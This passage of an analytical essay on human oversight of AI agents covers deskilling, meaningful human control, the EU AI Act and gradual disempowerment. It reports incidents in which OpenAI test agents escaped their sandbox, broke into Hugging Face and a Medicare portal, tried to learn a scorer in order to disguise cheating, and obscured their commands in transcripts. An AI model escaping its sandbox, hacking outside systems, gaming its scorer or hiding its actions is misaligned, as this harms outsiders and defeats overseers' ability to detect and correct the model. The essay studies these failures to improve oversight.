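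However, interruptions would have risen anyway, because a user who approves nothing in advance can correct the agent only by interrupting it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show users steering the work, but they are little evidence of whether the same users would catch a dangerous command. In the Python experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects.

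An interruption can also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A permission prompt would have appeared before the first deletion, and she could have refused it if she had read it properly. To compare the two strategies, someone would have to plant dangerous commands in the sessions of experienced users who supervise by interrupting, and count how many they stop in time.

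### Loss of practice

An overseer who reviews well today may get worse at it if the agent now does the work that taught her what to look for. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this about industrial operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* applies the argument to AI and asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts will lose the ability to notice a missing clause. It concludes that better AI can make oversight weaker. The only experiments on overseers it describes are flight-simulator studies in which pilots relied too much on an automated system. Those studies concern misplaced trust, which a person can have without losing any skill.

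Some direct evidence comes from Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel (Budzyń et al., 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

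Practice protects some skills better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their instrument scanning and handling of the controls had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of where the plane was. People who oversee AI agents rely mostly on this second kind of skill.

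The Python experiment suggests how much skill matters for catching errors. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment compared different people and included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so it doesn't show that anyone whose skills decline will drop from 57% to 17%. It still makes the worry about losing skill more serious for programmers than the spaceship game would suggest, because a programmer can read the agent's code herself, whereas the students could only watch another pilot and guess.

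Overseeing may be a skill that people can practise in its own right. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent, and they understood the results better. Suspicion may explain some of the improvement, as one participant said a failure had made him think there might be a trap. Overseers at work also can't count on someone telling them what they missed.

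An overseer would find it hard to notice a gradual loss of her own skill. The less experienced programmers in the experiment missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. If 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and an overseer's catch rate falls from 57% to 17%, her share of good outcomes falls only from 99.57% to 99.17%.

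## What effective human control requires

A firm can give an overseer a title, a stop button and training and still leave her with little control over the AI system she watches. Diplomats met the same problem in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed account of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one by extending Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the kind Jones had when he signed the contract, to people who act through machines.

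### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that a system must meet. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

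Good results don't establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new ones correctly. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow. It wasn't tracking wolves, because it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing can hold where tracking fails. Suppose a manager tosses a coin to choose between two job applicants. She knows exactly what a coin can do, and she knows that the loser may blame her for using one, so tracing holds. But the coin would have landed the same way however strong the case for either applicant. (If her only aim was to avoid favouritism, a coin serves it perfectly, so the verdict depends on which reasons count as relevant.)

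For the reverse case, suppose an army uses an autonomous weapon only in open desert, where it reliably spares civilians. The programmers know that it would fail in a town, but they consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but think the weapon would work anywhere. Tracking holds as long as the weapon stays in the desert, but tracing fails because nobody both knows the weapon's limits and feels responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this division between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The weapon's record would contain no failures until someone sent it to a town, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm,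 not just to identify a culprit afterwards.

Meeting both conditions doesn't put any particular person in control. A system may track the reasons of legislators, so a self-driving car that refuses to speed for a driver in a hurry can still be under meaningful human control. Nor does meeting the conditions guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both.

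The account's weakest point is the word "relevant". Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so two people could agree on everything a system would do and still disagree about whether humans control it. Defining control as the ability to bring about a chosen state avoids this problem, because the question becomes what each person is able to choose. But that definition doesn't settle whose choices should prevail, which matters a great deal for weapons and cars.

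Engineers can also achieve tracking by changing a system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could have a lane to itself. Similarly, a firm could let an AI agent tidy a copy of its customer list, so that a bad deletion doesn't affect the original.

### One overseer and four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

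Suppose a company uses an AI system to score job applicants and reject those with low scores. A human resources manager has the job of catching unfair rejections.

Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference. Her screen has a "reconsider" button, but if recruiters fill every interview slot before anyone reads the flagged cases, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Suppose the company fixes this, so that one click puts an applicant back on the list.

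She still has to know when to click. If the screen shows only names and scores, she can't see that the system has marked down everyone with a two-year gap in employment, many of whom were raising children. Epistemic access requires her to see the applications and know something about the system's weaknesses, though she doesn't need to know how it works inside.

Self-control means that she can decide on any available action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues include keeping her attention on the job. Most people's minds would wander while working through 300 rejections on a Friday afternoon, however well informed they were.

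The recruiter must also want to reduce the risk. She is supposed to invite only the best candidates, and the system rates the people she would reinstate as worse. Sterz and colleagues use this conflict between her roles as recruiter and overseer as an example of how an overseer's intentions can become unsuited to oversight. They add that an overseer who has to write a report after every override may let some bad outputs through to avoid writing one.

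By their definition, one missing condition is enough to make her ineffective. A measure that Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest for cases with nothing better shows why:

$$\text{share of failures put right} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}.$$

If she reviews half of the unfair rejections, recognises 40% of those as unfair, and reinstates 90% of the ones she recognises, she corrects $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, or 18% of them. If any factor is zero, so is the result. Her manager could order her to review every rejection, but if the rush cut her detection rate to 20%, the result would still be 18%.

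The conditions come in degrees, as Sterz and colleagues stress, and how much is enough depends on the context. A colleague may also supply what the overseer lacks. Someone in another office could recognise unfair rejections and pass them to her, and the two together might be effective although neither would be alone. Even if an overseer fails a condition and so cannot reduce the risk herself, appointing her can still do some good. If the system's developers expect her to find every bias, they may remove a few in advance, much as drivers slow down for an empty speed-camera box.

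### Preventing failures and finding them

Manheim and Homewood complain that writers on AI policy use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably. They reserve "control" for technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, and use "oversight" for measures taken afterwards or for management and governance. Engineers control a car's fuel injection by setting limits in advance, because it works too fast for anyone to supervise. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it.

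Oversight differs from control because oversight can't prevent a failure by itself. An anomaly detector may alert someone that a system is behaving strangely, but that person then needs a control, such as a way to shut the system down before it does harm. Likewise, a manager may discover through oversight that a hiring system penalises employment gaps, but somebody has to change the system or stop using it to protect later applicants.

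The same arrangement can count as either oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can treat the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as a control within a single system that includes the line. They accept that the choice is partly a management decision about how to document the system. Their usage also differs from the definition of control as an ability. Under that definition, the hiring manager controls who gets an interview for as long as she can reinstate people, even though she acts after the system has finished.

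Their classification is most useful as a set of requirements for firms. For each risk, they want a firm to state which measure addresses it, when that measure acts, what it depends on and how it could fail. Saying "there is a human in the loop" would not be enough. For example, the safety of a self-driving car may depend on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. If the owner starts sending children to school alone in the car, that measure no longer works, although the car has not changed.

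### Overseeing agents in a fly laboratory

AI agents are harder to oversee than a production line because they choose their own steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The report examines how people steer an agent beforehand, monitor it as it works and audit its work afterwards.

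In the auditing example, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. Its answers fell within the test's tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the researchers examined its method, they found that it had used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average.

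Suppose five flies have average speeds of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second. The mean is 14, which is also the speed of the middle fly. An agent that used only the middle fly would therefore give the correct answer without calculating the mean, much as the program that looked for snow gave correct answers. If the other four flies had all moved at 18, the mean would have been 17.2, but the agent would still have reported 14. A tester could discover this by changing the data for the other flies and rerunning the agent's code.

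That kind of test is attractive because the records of an agent's work can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

In the monitoring example, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick way to check the labels. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the plotted lines for the two front legs don't rise and fall in opposite phase, something has gone wrong. But this check can miss smaller errors. Python starts counting at 0 and MATLAB starts at 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible.

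Passi and Singh present this as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team ran the agents and then examined the results and records, rather than watching continuously. The example therefore shows what an overseer could usefully look for, but not that anyone could keep up with an agent while it runs.

Steering the agent meant deciding how much of the method to put in its instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test. An overseer, by contrast, wants the agent to use the right method, whoever thought of it. But she has to know the method and foresee where the agent might depart from it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to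 run with the maximal one.

Passi and Singh conclude that intervening helps only if the overseer already has knowledge of the agent, a usable view of its work and some control over it. In the systems they observed, companies mostly supplied ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, partly because these are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. Their examples come from one laboratory and don't show how common such failures are. The fly case still clearly shows that an agent can pass a check of its output while using a method its users would reject.

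### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must enable the overseer to do five things, which Sterz and colleagues relate to their own conditions roughly as follows.

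| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
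| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Causal power and self-control |

These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a developer may not have to meet all of them in every case. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*).

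Sterz and colleagues point out some gaps in the Act. It contains little that directly addresses the overseer's intentions, though its large penalties give organisations a reason to obey. Article 14 also refers to the system's output but not its input. A manager might interpret every score correctly without knowing that the system had received only the first page of each CV.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas that the Act lists, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

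### Can people do what the law asks?

The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance is probably the least useful of the five. A driver may know that motorways make people drowsy and still fall asleep on one. Sterz and colleagues discuss a broader criticism by the researcher Ben Green, who examined 41 policy documents on human oversight. He argues that the evidence doesn't show that people can supervise AI systems as these policies expect, and that requiring this supervision may lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

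People who oversee a system that rarely fails can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness", which may partly explain why testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is also odd to install a system because it outperforms people and then rely on those people to catch its mistakes.

Defenders of human oversight can point to training, though Sterz and colleagues report that its benefits have been inconsistent across studies. They cite a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues as evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training get better at spotting them later. But practice with familiar errors may not prepare an overseer for one that nobody anticipated.

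Organisations can also rely less on one person's alertness. The hiring manager could judge some applications before seeing their scores, so that the scores don't influence her first impression. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent or demand its records, and that they make oversight part of someone's paid work, with time set aside for it. Green wants evidence that people can provide this oversight before an organisation depends on it.

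Planted errors, like the three bad requests in the earlier example, could provide such evidence. Langer and colleagues include detecting and overriding wrong outputs among the measures of effective oversight. The company could invent ten applicants who meet every requirement, have the system reject them, and count how many the manager reinstates. If she reinstates only two of the ten even after training, the company should redesign her job or stop counting her as a safeguard.

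Green's criticism seems decisive against a lax reading of Article 14, under which a stop button and a training course would be enough. It is weaker against the actual text, which requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. If competent, trained overseers keep failing fair tests, that is good reason to think the system doesn't comply. But Article 14's list doesn't require such tests, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

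### Three Mile Island

When oversight fails, people often blame the overseer, even if she could not have prevented the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such an overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system instead of the person. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

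The plant had two separate water loops. The primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the secondary loop, where it produced steam to drive a turbine. A filter in the secondary loop had been clogging for weeks, but the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. At about four in the morning on 28 March, two maintenance workers accidentally cut off the secondary water while trying to clear a clogged pipe.

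The reactor shut down automatically, and backup pumps started within seconds, as designed. But two days earlier, someone had left a valve closed after a routine test, so the backup water couldn't get through. By Elish's account, nothing in the control room showed this. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water was draining through it.

The operators faced a confusing mass of alarms. No instrument directly measured how much cooling water was left, so they had to infer it from the level in an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps that were still running. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted. No deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

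Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Twenty years later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

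Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the managers who put off repairs and cut corners on valve tests, the designers of the control room, and the regulators who tolerated all this. Like a thermostat with a candle beside it, the operators were responding to a misleading reading. Their response was sensible given that reading, but it made the real problem worse.

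The operators at Three Mile Island had causal power, presumably had self-control, and surely wanted to prevent a meltdown, but they lacked epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, the operators were not responsible for the meltdown unless they could have worked out what was happening. That rule alone would excuse too many people. A drunk driver lacks self-control when he crashes, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. The operators' ignorance likewise traces back mainly to the people who designed and managed the plant.

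Imagining one part replaced at a time is a rough check on whether blame is correctly placed. If another competent crew would probably have made the same mistake with the same instruments, and the original crew would have avoided it with a proper water gauge, the instruments explain more of the accident than the crew does.

Courts have reached opposite verdicts on the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the plane into a climb that made it stall, killing all 228 people on board. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), Air France and Airbus blamed pilot error, and a French court acquitted them in 2023. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted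 them and held them "solely and entirely responsible". That ruling may understate the pilots' role, since AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the official investigation counted pilot error among several causes. Both companies said they would appeal.

Someone who uses an AI agent can end up in a similar position. Passi and Singh note that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt it at any time. That is little help to a user who can't tell when she needs to. (The operator of MJ Rathbun was not in this position, and could have read the agent's blog or switched it off.)

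Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do the work they will have to answer for, and that designers must make this check possible. The hiring manager could ask how many rejections she will have to review in an hour, what she will see of each application, and what happens to the people she reinstates. If the answers show that she can't do the job and the company appoints her anyway, responsibility for the unfair rejections she misses traces largely to the company.

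## How control could be lost without anyone noticing

The hiring manager can find out that she lacks control by asking a few questions about the job. But she needs a reason to ask, and as long as the system's choices look sensible she may never have one. Companies and whole societies could be in the same position, and the argument that they might lose control without noticing has four premises:

1. People judge whether they control a system mainly by whether its results are acceptable.
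2. Results can stay acceptable after people have lost the ability to correct the system.
3. Correction begins only when someone notices the loss.
4. By then, some of the means of correction may be gone.

The conclusion is only that this could happen. Nothing in the premises requires an AI system to want control, or to have it.

### What counts as losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The second condition excludes, for example, a system that escapes its limits for a week and is then shut down at modest cost.

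*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and bases its incident response plan on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". That distinction is sensible for planning, but people responding to an incident may not know which applies until they have tried everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, so a path might exist that nobody has found. It adds that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

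Bengio and colleagues write that humans would lose control only if AI systems were able to undermine it, tended to use that ability, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the ability, mostly in laboratory experiments, but not enough for humans to lose control. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some think that losing control could lead to human extinction, while others expect that systems will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch them.

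Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, but in a footnote they distinguish it from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Suppose a city uses an AI system to time its traffic lights. In an active loss, officials order longer crossings for pedestrians, and the system reports that it has complied but keeps the old timings. In a passive loss, the system would obey any order, but nobody gives one because the engineers who understood the junctions have retired and the officials approve whatever it proposes.

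Giving an order would tell the two cities apart. But the officials in the second city may not have lost control, since people who could correct a system still have reserve control even if they don't use it. They lose it when they can no longer tell what needs correcting, or can't run the lights without the system. Chin and colleagues point out that this can happen without the system gaining any control.

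### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. With the technical report that OpenAI published in August, readers can compare what the company's staff apparently believed with what its agents had done.

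| Date | What OpenAI's staff apparently believed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert came from a test that could safely continue | Agents had taken over an internal service the day before |
| 7 July | They had fixed the weaknesses, so testing could resume | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI might be one of the attacker's victims | OpenAI's agents were the attacker |
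| 19 July | A new alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face | It led them to the same agents |

On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests that day and announced its role on 21 July. It later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. One came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.

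Knowing whose agents they were did not tell investigators what the agents had been doing. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had thought one or two agents were involved until METR, a research institute, counted about 700. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could disguise their cheating. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as the work of models that turned to unacceptable methods when a task was hard. The explanation affects the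 remedy, because closing a security hole doesn't change what a model will try next.

Even this account may have gaps. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the outside investigators had so many records to read that they relied on AI agents, which sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another. Only a handful of these considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

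### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get some data from one Australian government body, it broke into an old statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament in November, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

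Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, didn't notice. OpenAI was the first to find out, by 12 August, 54 days after the event, while searching the records of billions of past runs. It didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an address for tips from the public. The subject didn't come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

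Services Australia's staff saw the email a day and a half after it arrived. It described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used, and staff began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The people who could repair the portal learned what the agent had done about a month after its developer did.

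In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. He said this had allowed the company to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. In November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of an urgent review, including a duty to report such behaviour immediately, but its announcement doesn't define when a model counts as out of control. Companies decide for themselves whether to disclose until a planned law takes effect. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the law is due in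 2027 and would create a regulator with power to test models and impose penalties.

### Testing the premises

One objection to the first premise is that serious organisations don't judge by results alone, but somebody still has to decide what a monitoring alert means. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and on 27 June the staff on call advised that the test needn't stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article, describes a similar difficulty in training. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other models to monitor them, so people can watch the scores rise without seeing what unwanted behaviour a model is learning.

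Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. So the premise seems right about people who are busy or pleased with the results, but an organisation can make it false by paying someone to look further.

A system that nobody can correct will often produce bad results soon, because circumstances change and nobody can adjust it. This is an objection to the second premise, but the loss of control can still go unnoticed. A system that people can correct and one that they can't may produce the same results until a correction is needed, which may take years. A test score can also stay high because a model has learned to cheat. And the bad results may affect people other than those running the system. In both incidents the first victims were outsiders, while OpenAI's own products continued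 as usual.

One objection to the third is that people correct many things without noticing that anything is wrong. Passwords expire on schedule, and voters can remove a government on a fixed date. OpenAI closed several of the agents' routes on 5 and 6 July, before its leaders understood how extensively the agents were communicating. This is a strong objection, and automatic limits may be the best protection against a loss of control that nobody notices. But such corrections can miss the real fault. OpenAI had repaired weaknesses in its software, but the agents' behaviour hadn't changed, and they found another weakness within days.

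An automatic limit also has to act without waiting for a person. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this allegation.

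The incidents give the fourth premise the least support. When OpenAI understood what was happening, it still had the means to respond. It stopped the tests, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected systems and, by 25 July, had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The damage to the evidence came closest to a loss of the means of correction. Some agents had learned to disguise the commands they ran, which altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators examined.

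Still, the premise is plausible where the means of correction wear out. People can recover control only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}} < t_{\text{gone}},$$

where the first two terms are the time it takes to notice the loss and to repair it, and the last is the time until the means of repair are gone. Suppose the city with automated traffic lights has ten engineers, needs five to run the lights by hand, and loses 15% of them each year without replacing them. After four years it has the equivalent of $10 \times 0.85^4 \approx 5.2$ engineers, and after five years only 4.4. A review every three years would catch the problem in time, but a review every six years would not, even if the lights had worked perfectly throughout.

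### Found and stopped?

The incidents can be read in two ways. One is that OpenAI wrongly believed it was containing its agents, and learned otherwise nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and 54 days after the one in Australia. The other is that the checks worked, though slowly, since people found both intrusions and the company shut down the agents behind the July attack. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, nobody lost control, because regaining it was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

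Both readings are partly right, but "found and stopped" overstates what OpenAI did. The activity inside Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and it discovered the Medicare intrusion in old records. On 20 July it did stop further activity by the agents, including an intrusion into its own systems. Detection seems to have become faster since then, if Kwon's 48 hours and the minutes mentioned in California's complaint are accurate. But these were different kinds of incident, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

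A more serious problem is that we only know about the incidents somebody noticed. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80. (Not all of these were successful attacks.) Neither number includes incidents that OpenAI missed.

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they haven't seen, and it could help here. Suppose live monitoring finds 40 incidents and a separate review of the records finds 30, of which 20 were already among the 40. The review caught half of the incidents that the monitoring caught. If it caught half of all incidents, the total is

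$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

Together the two searches found 50 incidents, so about 10 more were missed by both. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If the incidents that monitoring misses are also the ones that leave misleading records, the true number is higher.

### Gradual disempowerment

OpenAI could shut down an experimental model and carry on with its business. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a passive loss of control that would be much harder to reverse, because it would affect the institutions people use to correct problems. They argue that the economy, culture and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems have never been able to run without people. They think this dependence is easy to underrate, since nobody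 has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, firms have less reason to make what workers want, and strikes become less effective. A firm that insists on close human oversight becomes slower than its competitors and may go out of business.

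Culture has similarly depended on people to carry its beliefs and customs, so those that badly harmed their carriers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas among themselves.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to those citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and using AI for policing could be even freer to ignore its citizens. The state could replace lost wages by paying everyone an income from AI profits, but this would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less.

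Much of this loss of control could happen during an economic boom. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share that goes to people falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, but the share of spending they direct falls to a sixth of what it was. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Anyone judging by wages would see improvement for most of that time.

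People have never fully controlled the economy, so at first they would mostly lose influence. But they use that influence, through elections, taxes and strikes, to correct problems, so losing enough of it would also take away control that they do have.

### Resistance and delegation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Jedlička also stresses that people act on how they interpret events. Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, whether or not they are right. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may resist long before it does.

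This is also a good objection to the first and third premises, because fear can prompt a correction while results are still fine. It is less decisive against Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome resistance. They give reasons to expect this, but neither they nor Jedlička shows whether resistance would succeed. Australia's government reacted quickly once it knew about the Medicare intrusion, but it couldn't react during the twelve weeks before anyone told it.

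A post on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are selfish and often incompetent, and aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue what people want, might manage difficult problems better and so increase people's effective control. But people who delegate work to these systems keep control only if the systems would change course when those people changed their minds. Otherwise, people are merely lucky, in Barry's sense, that the results suit them.

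The post also suggests that society could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time. This is an advantage only if people can see the problems. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still produce. These figures would measure how much AI does, but not whether people could take the work back. For example, a hospital might let an AI system draw up every staff rota and still be able to go back to doing it by hand within a week.

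A direct test would be to take the work back for a while. The city could have its engineers run the traffic lights by hand for one week each year. If they can't manage it, the city will find out while some of them are still there to train others.
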